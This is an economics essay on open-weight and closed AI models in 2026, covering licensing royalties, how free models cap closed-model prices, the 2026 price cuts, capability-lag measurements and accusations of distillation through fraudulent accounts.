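Meta's behaviour in October 2026 follows the pattern in Habibi's data. According to Lambert's *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026), Muse Spark Open was weaker than the Chinese open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, so Meta had no performance lead to charge for. Lambert ranked Muse Wonder close to the best closed models, and Meta charged for it. Chinese specialist labs fit the pattern less well. They own few products that would benefit from outside improvements, and Interconnects' *Kimi K3* describes Moonshot's model as the strongest open-weight model yet announced. Habibi's theory would predict, for both reasons, that Moonshot kept it closed.

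### Why specialist labs give away their main product

In Cournot's example, the owner of product A gains when product B becomes free. The specialist labs mostly sell models, which are product B here, though some have other income. Before its stock market listing in January 2026, Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, earned most of its revenue by installing models on customers' own computers. MiniMax earned most of its revenue from consumer apps for companionship and video. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, which paid for its early work. These businesses might cover the cost of a free model, but they are too small to explain why so many labs give their models away.

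A better explanation is that the labs needed customers to notice them. Interconnected says that Moonshot kept its first Kimi model closed, opened the later ones because the first drew so little interest, and then slowly won users who found Kimi effective and cheap for coding. Kimi K3 reached the front page of the *New York Times* when it came out in July 2026. The comparison is useful because the same company tried both policies. But Kimi also became a much better model in the meantime, and a good closed model might have won attention too.

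Open weights also help Chinese companies reach the many foreign businesses that won't send confidential data to a service run from China but may be willing to run a Chinese model on their own machines. Lambert finds that Western open-weight models attract far more users than Chinese ones of similar size and performance, even though the Chinese models usually come out first. If foreign customers are that reluctant when they can inspect and host the model themselves, a closed Chinese service would probably struggle even more. A lab that can't win these customers with a closed service gives up little by releasing the weights to them.

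Recruitment may matter as well. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese technology publication 36Kr in 2024 that the company lost little by publishing its research and that engineers found it rewarding when others followed their work. He thought DeepSeek's main protection was its team and culture. Founders have an incentive to say this to prospective employees, but it's plausible that researchers prefer a lab where outsiders can see their work. Recruitment alone probably doesn't justify giving away an expensive model, since a lab could publish papers and keep the weights private.

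The Chinese government is another possible backer. Interconnects reports that President Xi Jinping committed the country's AI industry to open source and worldwide use in a speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026. A lab that closed its best model soon afterwards might lose official goodwill. But the speech itself doesn't fund training, and Alibaba's closed models show that the government has tolerated exceptions. The labs had also adopted open weights well before the speech, so it probably strengthened a policy they already had commercial reasons to follow.

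Some of the funding for free models comes from companies that sell complements to them. Alibaba disclosed in 2024 that it had paid about $800 million for roughly 36% of Moonshot. Alibaba rents out computers, so it can gain from a popular free model even if Moonshot earns little. The complement explanation can therefore apply to a lab through its shareholders, although Alibaba may simply have expected its Moonshot shares to rise in value.

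The labs can also sell access to the models they give away. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 only through its own service from 16 July and released the weights 11 days later. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and is a 1.56-terabyte download, so few customers can run it themselves, and the rest have to pay somebody to run it. Moonshot could not serve everyone who wanted the model and had to pause new sign-ups during the rush.

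A lab loses less by letting others host its model when it lacks the computers to meet demand itself. Suppose customers want to spend $30 million a month on a model, but its developer can serve only $10 million of that demand. If nobody else hosts the model, the developer collects $10 million and turns the rest away. If other hosts serve the remaining $20 million and pay the developer 15%, it collects $13 million. But if the developer later acquires enough computers to serve everyone, leaving that $20 million to other hosts means giving up $17 million a month after their $3 million in fees, less whatever it saves by not running the model. A lab may therefore become less willing to let others host its model once it can buy more chips.

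### Licences that charge the hosts

The developer needs a legal claim on the hosts to collect that 15%, and several recent licences create one. The table shows how licence conditions have changed.

| Model | Who must take extra steps | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (2024) | Companies with more than 700 million monthly users | Ask Meta for a licence |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | Products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue | Display the name "Kimi K2" |
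| Kimi K3 (2026) | Companies that sell hosted models and, with their affiliates, have more than $20 million in revenue over any 12 months | Make a separate agreement with Moonshot |
| MiniMax Music 3 | Companies with $20 million or more in yearly revenue | Get authorisation from MiniMax |
| Muse Spark Open (2026) | Companies that sell it as a hosted service and have passed $20 million in gross revenue over 12 months | Make a separate agreement with Meta |

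The user limit in Meta's older licence was aimed at a handful of giant rivals. The Llama 3.2 terms let everyone else use, modify and redistribute the models for free, provided they displayed the words "Built with Llama". A cloud company below the limit could sell access without paying Meta. The newer licences are aimed at hosts of modest size. Interconnected calls Moonshot's threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it.

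Accounts of Meta's new threshold disagree. The figure in the table comes from Riley and closely resembles the one in the Kimi K3 clause, which programmer Simon Willison quotes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026) as $20 million over any consecutive 12 months. Lambert puts Meta's limit at $20 million a month across a company's entire business, or $240 million a year. A host with yearly revenue of $100 million would need an agreement under Riley's figure but not Lambert's. Amazon, Microsoft and Google exceed both limits. Meta's announcement mentions only "limited commercial terms" under which many developers can use the model for free.

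Most ordinary users pay nothing under either account. A company can use Muse Spark Open internally, and Riley reports that developers can adapt it or build it into their own software without a fee. They must display a label and may not use the model for military purposes or critical infrastructure. Lambert adds that the conditions extend to the model's outputs, so it is unclear whether another developer can safely train on them. This is in tension with Zuckerberg's August essay, which defended distillation on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe", as ABC News reported in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026).

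A royalty partly reverses the effect of giving a model away. In the earlier example, product B cost $20 to serve, hosts sold it at that price, and A's owner earned $1,600. If B's developer charges hosts $5 a unit, the price of B rises to $25. A's owner then does best by charging $37.50, selling 37.5 units and earning about $1,406. The developer collects $188, slightly less than the $194 that A's owner loses. A company that earns its money only from the complement, such as Nvidia, therefore has no reason to charge a royalty on its own free models, but a specialist lab does. Meta's decision to restrict hosts suggests it now wants either some income from the model itself or some control over who profits from it.

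It's still uncertain how much these clauses will bring in. Willison reports that when Moonshot released the Kimi K3 weights, seven providers were already offering the model on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, most at the same token prices as Moonshot. Royalties could explain why they didn't undercut it, but so could a shortage of computers or the cost of running such a large model. Enforcement may also be weak. Lambert says almost nobody obeys the labelling rules in earlier licences, and he expects Meta to pursue only the worst violations.

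Licensing can still become a business in its own right. According to Comfy's *MiniMax commercial licensing*, companies can buy a MiniMax licence through Comfy for either a fixed monthly fee or a negotiated yearly price. MiniMax charges larger companies to use the music model in the table, which it built by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Alibaba had released Qwen3-8B for free under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use without a royalty.

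For Chinese labs, these agreements also bring a political risk. Previously, an American host could download the weights and sell access without dealing with the developer. Peter Harrell, a former US official quoted by Interconnected, has argued that it's unclear whether courts would let the government prohibit that. Once the host signs a contract with Moonshot, officials can try to block that transaction, and sanctions on Moonshot would clearly apply to it.

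### Whether the specialist labs can continue

Moonshot's pause in July 2026 showed that it had more demand than it could serve. A company in this position can't easily pay for its next model out of sales, because each additional subscriber needs computing power it doesn't have. American export controls on chips make the shortage harder to fix. Royalties from foreign hosts would help, since those hosts can buy chips that Moonshot cannot.

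DeepSeek raised its prices in August 2026. Competition from other hosts of the same weights limits how far above serving cost it can set them. If the increase lasts, it will suggest that DeepSeek had been charging close to or below cost, or that other hosts were also short of computing capacity. In either case, the increase would help DeepSeek cover the cost of serving users but would do much less to pay for training, an expense other hosts avoid.

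Investors can cover that expense for some time. Zhipu and MiniMax have sold shares to the public, and Interconnected expects Moonshot to do so before long. Public shareholders may fund losses while a lab is growing, but they will eventually ask why other companies earn money from its models. Lambert noted in mid-October 2026 that Moonshot had released no successor to Kimi K3 since July, and Zhipu had released none to GLM 5.3 since August. Gaps of two or three months are too short to show that either company is running out of money or changing its policy.

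A lab can earn more without ending its open-weight releases altogether. It can charge the larger companies that host its models, keep its best model for paying customers, as Alibaba has done, or sell each new model for longer before giving it away. Moonshot waited 11 days before releasing the weights of Kimi K3, and Meta waited about two months with Muse Spark 1.2. A longer wait would give the lab more time to earn back its training costs, but it would also leave customers who wanted the newest model with fewer free alternatives to the frontier labs.

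## How a free model limits the price of a closed one

A free model can limit a closed model's price even if it isn't as good. Customers compare the total cost of finishing the work with each model, including the cost of fixing mistakes, which limits how much extra a closed lab can charge.

### How hosts bring the price down

Suppose, using invented figures, that a host rents a server with eight AI chips for $24 an hour. By processing many customers' requests at once, the server generates 5,000 tokens a second, or 18 million an hour, so serving costs the host $1.33 per million tokens. If the host charges $4, a competitor can download the same weights, rent the same kind of server and charge $3. Hosts can keep undercutting each other until the price barely covers their costs. Taboga makes this point about DeepSeek R1, whose price could not stay far above the cost of renting chips because no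 single company controlled the supply.

Hosts' costs vary, though. A server that is busy only half the time costs $2.67 per million tokens, so a bank running the model for its own staff may pay more than a host with steady traffic would charge. Chip rents rise when demand is high, and some hosts owe the developer a royalty. A closed lab benefits from higher hosted prices because the limit on its own price rises by the same amount.

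### What a better model is worth

Say an insurer uses AI to process claims. An open model costs $0.40 per claim and gets 85% of them right, while a closed model gets 95% right. Each failure costs H dollars to repair, which covers finding the mistake, correcting it and making good any damage. With either model, the insurer's expected cost per claim is

price + (chance of failure × H)

This comes to 0.40 + 0.15H for the open model, and for the closed model to its price plus 0.05H. The insurer will therefore prefer the closed model as long as its price is below

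0.40 + (0.95 − 0.85) × H = 0.40 + 0.10H

The closed lab can charge up to $3.40 if a repair costs $30, which is more than eight times the open model's price, but only up to $0.90 if a repair costs $5.

If a new version of the open model gets 93% of claims right at the same price, the limit falls to 0.40 + 0.02H.

| Cost of a repair | Limit when the open model succeeds 85% of the time | Limit at 93% |
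|---|---|---|
| $5 | $0.90 | $0.50 |
| $30 | $3.40 | $1.00 |
| $300 | $30.40 | $6.40 |

The open model improved by only eight percentage points, but the premium the closed lab can charge over the open model's price fell by four-fifths. If the closed model costs $0.60 per claim to serve, the lab's margin on claims with $30 repairs drops from 82% to 40%. On claims with $5 repairs, the lab can no longer cover its serving cost.

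The lab can recover some of the premium by improving its own model. If the model got 99% of claims right, the lab could charge $2.20 where repairs cost $30. But there is little room to improve on easy work. Where the free model already succeeds 98% of the time, the lab could charge a premium of only 2% of the cost of a repair, even for a perfect model.

The limit on the closed model's price also falls when results are cheap to check. A programmer who asks a model for a small function can test the result and ask again if it fails. If checking cost nothing and every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the open model would need 1/0.85 attempts on average, at a cost of $0.47 per finished task. The closed model would need 1/0.95 attempts, so its lab could charge no more than about $0.45 per attempt. In practice, a model that fails on a difficult problem will often fail again, so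 the closed model has a larger advantage than in this calculation. Still, free models limit prices first on work that is easy or cheap to check, such as extracting data from forms or writing routine code with good tests. Labs can charge a premium for longest on hard work where mistakes are expensive and difficult to spot.

Switching costs let a lab charge existing customers somewhat more than the limit, but competition from another closed lab can keep the price well below it. If a rival's model also gets 95% of claims right and sells for $2, the lab can't charge more than $2, even though the open model alone would allow $3.40. The open model then has no effect on the price until it gets about 90% of claims right.

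### Cost per token and cost per task

The $0.40 in the example is the price of a task, but labs and hosts publish prices per token. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs models through the same set of tests and adds up the cost, so the two kinds of price can be compared. The table gives Taboga's figures for four models around the time of Kimi K3's release in July 2026, with list prices in dollars per million tokens.

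| Model | Input | Output | Cost of the full evaluation | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 10.00 | 50.00 | $5,631 | 73 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.00 | 30.00 | $3,443 | 69 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.00 | 15.00 | $2,437 | 33 |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.40 | 4.40 | $712 | 177 |

K3's output tokens cost half as much as Sol's, but evaluating it cost only 29% less. K3 used about 130 million output tokens on the tests, compared with a median of about 63 million for other models. Sol used at most 115 million, which is what its $3,443 bill would have bought if all of it had gone on output. The same calculation gives a maximum of 113 million for Fable 5.

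Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts K3 two points behind Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis index at 30% of the price. Running the evaluation on K3 cost 43% as much as on Fable 5, so K3 limited the price of closed models less than its token prices suggest. If we ignore differences in quality, Sol would have matched K3's evaluation cost at an output price of about $21, above K3's $15. GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, completed the evaluation for less than a third of K3's cost but scored lower.

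K3 was also slow. A 10,000-token answer would take about five minutes on K3, under two and a half on Sol and about one on GLM-5.2. That may not matter for work that runs overnight, but a programmer waiting for an answer might pay to avoid the delay.

A new version of a model can cost more or less to use even when token prices stay the same. The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance* reports that Opus 4.7 cost 30 to 40% more per task than Opus 4.6 at the same token prices. Opus 5's token prices were half of Fable 5's, but its average cost per test task was only 26% lower ($2.03 against $2.75), according to *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*.

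With Opus 5.5, by contrast, Anthropic cut token prices by 20% from those of Opus 5 but estimated that typical work would cost about 40% less, because the new model finishes tasks with fewer tokens (Franzen, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, 2026). The saving depends on the effort setting, which controls how much reasoning the model does. The 40% applies at the default setting, and Opus 5.5 costs more at the maximum (Digital Matters, *Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026). A customer can avoid most of these traps by running a sample of its own work through each model and dividing the total cost, including repairs, by the number of finished tasks.

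### Using the expensive model only for hard steps

Most jobs have some steps that are easier than others. Routing means sending each task, or each step of a task, to the cheapest model that can do it. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) suggests using Sol to resolve the uncertainties in a coding job and write a plan, then using the much cheaper Luna to make the changes and run the tests. Customers could also give the simpler steps to an open-weight model, which would then take business from a closed lab without matching its best model.

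In the insurer example, with repairs at $30 and the closed model priced at its limit of $3.40, using either model alone costs the insurer $490 per 100 claims. If the insurer can check results cheaply, it can run every claim through the open model and send only the 15 failures to the closed one, which gets 10 of them right. It then pays $40 for the open model, $51 for the closed model and $150 to repair the last five claims, a total of $241. This cuts the insurer's costs by about half and the lab's revenue from $340 to $51.

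The lab could respond by raising its price. The insurer would pay up to $20 for each of the 15 hard claims, since above that it would rather repair them by hand. At $20, the lab would earn $300 from the insurer and have far fewer claims to serve, but it would lose every customer that hadn't set up routing. Selling several models at different prices partly solves this problem, because customers with easy work can buy a cheaper one.

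Routing saves less when a long agent session changes models partway through. A cache works only for the model that created it, so a model that takes over has to read the whole conversation at the full input price. The 100-step coding task from earlier costs $7.16 on GPT-6.2 Astra. If Astra does the first 20 steps and GPT-6 Luna does the other 80, the cost is about $0.92. If the 20 hard steps come at the end, it is about $3.38, because Astra first has to read 160,000 tokens of earlier work and then re-read a long conversation at every step. (Both figures assume that the two models use the same number of tokens, and they ignore the surcharge for storing text in the cache.)

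In its July post, OpenAI estimated that Luna outperformed Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at a cost per task nearly 99% lower. Luna's token prices were about 98% lower, so the estimate implies that Luna also used fewer tokens. If the result applied to a customer's own work, sending that work to Luna instead of Fable 5 would save almost the whole bill. However, OpenAI chose the test and was selling Luna. Each model also did every task alone, so the comparison doesn't measure the saving from the division of work that the post suggests. A real routing system has to recognise the hard steps, and each wrong guess means another attempt or a repair.

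### Prices from January 2025 to late 2026

DeepSeek R1 came out in January 2025 at $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens. OpenAI's o1-preview, an earlier reasoning model, cost $15 and $60, about 27 times as much. R1 was also cheaper than general-purpose closed models, including GPT-4o at $2.50 and $10. Taboga found R1 roughly equal to OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and science, so customers with that kind of work had little reason to pay the difference. Eighteen months later, Kimi K3 was also close to the best closed models, but its output price was half of Sol's, a much smaller discount than R1's.

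The price of a fixed level of ability has fallen steadily over a longer period. Mozilla estimates that the price of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 fell about 60-fold in 45 months, or roughly threefold each year. Prices for the best models have moved less regularly. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 at a third of its predecessor's price, as *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* reported, and kept the new rate of $5 and $25 for Opus 5 in July 2026.

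OpenAI and Anthropic made a series of price cuts between June and September 2026. The table draws mainly on Woolf's timeline, but Terra's launch price comes from an OpenAI announcement that Willison quotes. Token prices are in dollars per million. The last column gives the cost of the 100-step coding task, assuming every model uses the same number of tokens.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Input | Output | Cache read | 100-step task |
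|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | Claude Fable 5 | 10.00 | 50.00 | 1.00 | $13.90 |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.00 | 30.00 | 0.50 | $7.20 |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.50 | 15.00 | 0.25 | $3.60 |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.00 | 6.00 | 0.10 | $1.44 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 5.00 | 25.00 | 0.50 | $6.95 |
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Terra, new price | 2.00 | 12.00 | 0.20 | $2.88 |
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna, new price | 0.20 | 1.20 | 0.02 | $0.29 |
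| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol, three-month offer | 4.00 | 20.00 | 0.40 | $5.56 |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 | 10.00 | 50.00 | 0.25 | $6.48 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 10.00 | 50.00 | 1.00 | $13.90 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol | 2.00 | 10.00 | 0.20 | $2.78 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.01 | $0.14 |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.00 | 20.00 | 0.20 | $3.58 |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.00 | 10.00 | 0.10 | $1.79 |

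OpenAI confirmed in its July post that it had cut Luna's price by 80% and Terra's by 20%, and had left Sol's unchanged. It cut prices again in September, this time by half, measuring Sol's reduction from its temporary August price. Compared with June, Sol's input price had fallen by 60%, its output price by two-thirds, and Luna's prices by at least 90%. An OpenAI spokesperson said the September rates were permanent (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models, slashing API costs*).

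The headline prices of the most capable models didn't change over the same months. Fable 5.1 cost the same $10 and $50 as Fable 5, and OpenAI set the same prices for GPT-6 Astra two days later. But Anthropic had cut Fable's cache-read price by 75%, which reduced the cost of the long coding task by more than half. At launch, Astra cost over twice as much as Fable 5.1 for that task.

The labs also released cheaper models that made these flagships harder to justify. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) rates Opus 5.5 as equal to Fable 5.1 on most work, three weeks after Fable 5.1 launched at two and a half times the price. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* says that Sol nearly matches Astra on coding and professional work for a fifth of the price, less than four weeks after Astra came out. Customers could therefore get much of a flagship's ability for far less without switching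 labs. By November, both labs had cut their flagship prices to $8 and $40.

Some prices had risen or were due to rise. DeepSeek had raised its prices in August. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Puts Typical Token-Billed Claude Opus 5.5 Savings at 40%* (2026) reported that Google would end the introductory price of Gemini 4 Argon on 1 December and charge $4 and $20, the same as Opus 5.5. Google's list also showed the price of Gemini 3.8 Flash doubling on 1 January 2027. The average cost per token still fell to 43% of its April level, according to data from Vercel's model marketplace that Woolf reproduces, although some of that decline probably came from customers moving to cheaper models.

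### Why OpenAI and Anthropic cut their prices

The labs attribute the cuts to lower serving costs, while other observers credit competition between the closed labs or pressure from open-weight models. We would expect each of these causes, acting alone, to produce a different pattern of cuts.

| Explanation | Cheapest models | Middle models | Flagships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower serving costs | Cuts in line with savings | Cuts in line with savings | Cuts in line with savings |
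| Rivalry between closed labs | Cuts where closed rivals are similar | Cuts where closed rivals are similar | Cuts where closed rivals are similar |
| Open-weight competition | Deepest cuts | Smaller cuts, growing as open models improve | Little change |
| What happened, June to November | Luna down about 90% | Sol down 60 to 67%, Opus down 20% | Headline prices unchanged until a 20% cut by November |

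Serving costs fell. OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite its kernels, the core code that carries out a model's calculations, and OpenAI's engineers credit this and related work with cutting serving costs by 20%. According to the July post, Sol's experiments also made token generation more than 15% more efficient. If the two gains are separate, the total saving would be about 30%. Anthropic also said that Opus 5.5 needs less computing power than Opus 5, and that its price reflects this.

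A cost saving of 20 or 30% is enough to explain Terra's 20% price cut in July, but it can't explain Luna's 80% cut, which took its input price from $1 to $0.20. If the new price covers the serving cost after a 30% saving, that cost was at most about $0.29 before the saving, so OpenAI's margin at the original price was at least 71%. Otherwise, OpenAI was selling Luna below cost after the cut, or had made further savings on it that it didn't report. OpenAI did refer to years of improvements in how it builds and serves models, but savings made before June would mean that Luna's margin was already high when it launched. Cost savings also don't explain why, on the same day, OpenAI cut the price of one model by 80% and a related one by 20%, and left a third unchanged.

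Open-weight competition fits that pattern better. DeepSeek V4 Flash had been on sale since April at $0.14 and $0.28, and Luna launched at $1 and $6 for similar work. OpenAI cut its prices three weeks after the models' launch, much sooner than usual. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) named cheap Chinese open-weight models as one source of pressure. Woolf points to OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost per task, in which Luna would have lost to another DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, without the cut. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI overestimated what customers would pay for Luna and then corrected the price.

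But Luna faced competition from closed models as well as from DeepSeek. eWeek's *OpenAI Responds to AI Cost Pressure With Deep GPT-5.6 Price Cuts* lists both Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Chinese models as rivals to Luna. Competition from either could have forced Luna's price down.

Luna's second cut is harder to attribute to DeepSeek. In September, a few weeks after DeepSeek raised its prices, OpenAI halved Luna's input price to $0.10 and lowered its output price to $0.50. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash then cost $0.15 for input and $0.60 for output at quiet times, and twice that at busy ones. A closed model that is at least as good as an open one can keep its customers without being cheaper. Unless another host was selling DeepSeek's models for much less, OpenAI had another reason for the cut, such as matching a closed rival, passing on lower costs or trying to win more high-volume work.

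Competition from Kimi K3 may have led OpenAI to cut Sol's price. Moonshot released K3's weights in late July, and in August OpenAI cut Sol's price by 20% for input and a third for output. If Sol still needed the same number of tokens, running the Artificial Analysis evaluation at the new price would have cost between $2,295 and $2,754, roughly in line with the $2,437 for K3, the best open model. But the cut also made Sol cheaper than Claude Opus 5, released four weeks earlier, so it is equally consistent with competition between the closed labs.

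The evidence for rivalry is strongest among the middle and top models. GPT-6 Sol launched at the same price as Claude Sonnet 5 and on the same day as Opus 5.5. A week later OpenAI halved Sol's cache-read price to 5% of its input price, the same ratio as for Opus 5.5. According to *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of Sol was full of comparisons with Claude, including a claim that Sol beat Opus 5 on a test of business tasks at 9% of the cost. In *What AI slowdown?* (Forlini and Nolan, 2026), Ara Kharazian, lead economist at Ramp, said that OpenAI and Anthropic were in a price war that was reducing their ability to profit from AI.

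By November the two labs charged the same for their flagships, and Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 cost the same as Luna. These matching prices are stronger evidence of rivalry than the same-day launches, because a company can change its prices overnight, whereas each lab must have prepared its model long before it saw the other's price. Open-weight models were furthest behind at the top of the range, so rivalry or lower costs are more likely than open-weight competition to have caused the flagship price cuts.

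The three causes also affect one another. Even a monopolist passes on part of a cost saving. With the demand curve from Cournot's example and a single product, a fall in serving cost from $20 to $10 would reduce a monopolist's best price from $60 to $55. Competing labs would pass on more, so the size of the price cut from a given technical improvement depends on competition. Competition may also be why a lab works on efficiency. *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* (Mills, 2026) argues that the spread of open-weight models is pushing the leading labs to focus on cost. If Anthropic designed Opus 5.5 to be cheap because it feared losing customers to such models, its lower serving cost was partly a result of competition.

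Customers don't separate the causes either. The Information's *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control* reports that speakers at a conference credited both open models and the labs' cheaper releases with helping businesses control costs. Price lists alone don't show how much of each cut came out of the labs' margins. Luna's first price cut is the clearest case of lost pricing power, because it was far larger than the savings OpenAI reported and the model had not changed.

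## How fast free models catch up, and the rules that could slow them

A closed lab can charge a premium only while its model does a customer's work better than a free one. The capability lag, the time an open-weight model takes to match a closed one, therefore determines how long the lab has to earn back its development costs. The lag became a political question in July 2026, when policymakers in Washington were discussing several policies that would have lengthened it.

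### What a longer lead is worth

Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and free models match it four months after launch, at which point competition pushes its price down to serving cost. To break even, the lab has to earn $250 million a month above serving cost during those four months. That figure rises to $500 million if free models catch up in two months and falls to about $167 million if they take six.

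The example leaves out several things. A lab reuses data, software and methods from one model in the next, so if $400 million of the $1 billion pays for reusable work, it can spread that cost over several models. Some customers also keep paying after a free model catches up, because switching is expensive. But a new model takes time to win customers, and a closed rival may match it before any free model does.

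Labs also replace their own models every few months. A lab that keeps doing this always has some lead, and its income depends on the size of that lead. Suppose open and closed models both improve by two percentage points a month at handling claims for the insurer that pays $30 to repair each mishandled one. A four-month lag means a gap of eight points, which lets the closed lab charge $2.40 more per claim than the open model costs. A two-month lag allows only $1.20. If both improved by three points a month, a four-month lag would be worth $3.60, so the same lag is worth more when progress is fast.

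### Measuring the lag

When an open-weight model comes out, a researcher can take its test score and look up when a closed model first did as well. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, defines the lag as

lag = D − T

where D is the open model's release date and T is the first date on which any closed model had an equal or higher score. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index in June 2026, a level that GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. But Fable 5 already scored 60, and nobody can calculate the lag at that level until a free model gets there. Kimi K3 reached 57 a month later. Levels that free models haven't reached drop out of the calculation, which tends to make the lag look shorter than it is.

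The research organisation Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight index points, since January 2026. Eight points is roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart, so four months may understate how much better the best closed models were. According to Mozilla, the gap had narrowed to five points by 1 September.

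Mozilla made its own estimate from data published by METR, an organisation that tests how long a task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Mozilla put the lag at 4.4 months. The task length for closed models was doubling every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means that closed models could handle tasks

2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74

times as long. If the best closed model can manage a 12-hour task half the time, the best open one can manage a task of about seven hours. Mozilla also found that the task length for open models was doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would draw level in about 11 months. Epoch AI's index gives less reason to expect this, since the lag on it grew slightly between October 2025 and May 2026.

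Averages like these combine very different kinds of work. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, covers only hacking skills. The institute tested models on 70 short exercises and on simulated company networks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists separate estimates for hacking and for reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

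| Test | Lag of the best open models | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | About 3 months | October 2025 |
| Epoch AI, general index | About 4 months | May 2026 |
| AISI, short hacking exercises | 4 months | July 2026 |
| AISI, long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months | July 2026 |
| Mozilla, length of tasks | 4.4 months | September 2026 |
| Epoch AI, furniture assembly | About 7 months | September 2026 |
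| Epoch AI, hacking index | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 |

AISI's longer figure comes from a 32-step network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to the eleventh step and then stalled, ending about where the older Opus 4.5 did. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the short exercises because it has only a few such networks to test on. AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so free models had been catching up. But it warned that they might not repeat the large jump two closed models made in April 2026. Epoch AI's October figure suggests the lag in hacking may have grown again after that jump, although the two organisations used different tests.

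Closed models also kept a clear lead in professional work. Mozilla reports that Fable 5 was 92 Elo points ahead of Kimi K3 on a test of expert knowledge work. A lead of that size means winning about 63% of head-to-head comparisons. When models had to find several facts in a text of a million tokens, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%. But K3 ranked first at building web pages when it came out, so closed labs could not charge more for being better at that task.

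A free model that catches up is often much cheaper to use. On hacking exercises that both models solved every time, AISI found that Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task at list prices and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. A lab whose model has lost its lead may have to cut its price by more than half to compete.

### Distillation

One way to shorten the lag is distillation, in which a lab puts many questions to a strong model and trains its own model to give similar answers. Labs routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. A competitor that distils a leading lab's model gets some of the benefit of that lab's research without paying for it.

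In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

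Anthropic made a larger accusation in June, in a letter to two senators. It said that operators affiliated with Alibaba had held more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to a report carried by Euronext. That is about 26 exchanges per account per day, no more than a busy programmer might have, so Anthropic has to look for coordinated timing and repetitive questions across many accounts. If the answers averaged 2,000 tokens and cost $25 per million tokens, Alibaba would have paid only about $1.4 million for them, though it would still have had to train its own model on them.

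The accused companies have said little. Alibaba did not immediately respond to the June letter, and Taboga reports that Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using such data to train K3. China's commerce ministry denied the charge in a statement translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*. The ministry said that the accusations lacked evidence, that Chinese models came out too soon after American ones to have been copied from them, and that many American companies distil Chinese models.

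The ministry's point about timing has some force against the accusation Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief technology adviser, made in July that Moonshot had distilled Fable. Fable 5 had been on sale for less than seven weeks when K3 came out, so its answers could probably have influenced only the last stages of K3's training. The timing doesn't weaken the February accusation, which concerned earlier Claude models. Anthropic says it matched account data to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. If so, that is good evidence that Moonshot collected Claude's answers, but it doesn't show how much they improved K3.

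Taboga gives a reason to think that copying has limits. A model that learns by imitation sees only the situations its teacher gets into, so after a mistake that its teacher would not have made, it has no examples of how to recover. If the chance of such a mistake is ε at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one in a task of T steps is

1 − (1 − ε)^T

If a model has a 1% chance of making an error at each step, its chance of making at least one error is about 10% over ten steps, 63% over 100 and 99% over 500. Frontier labs address this with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, receives a score for the result and so practises recovering from its own errors.

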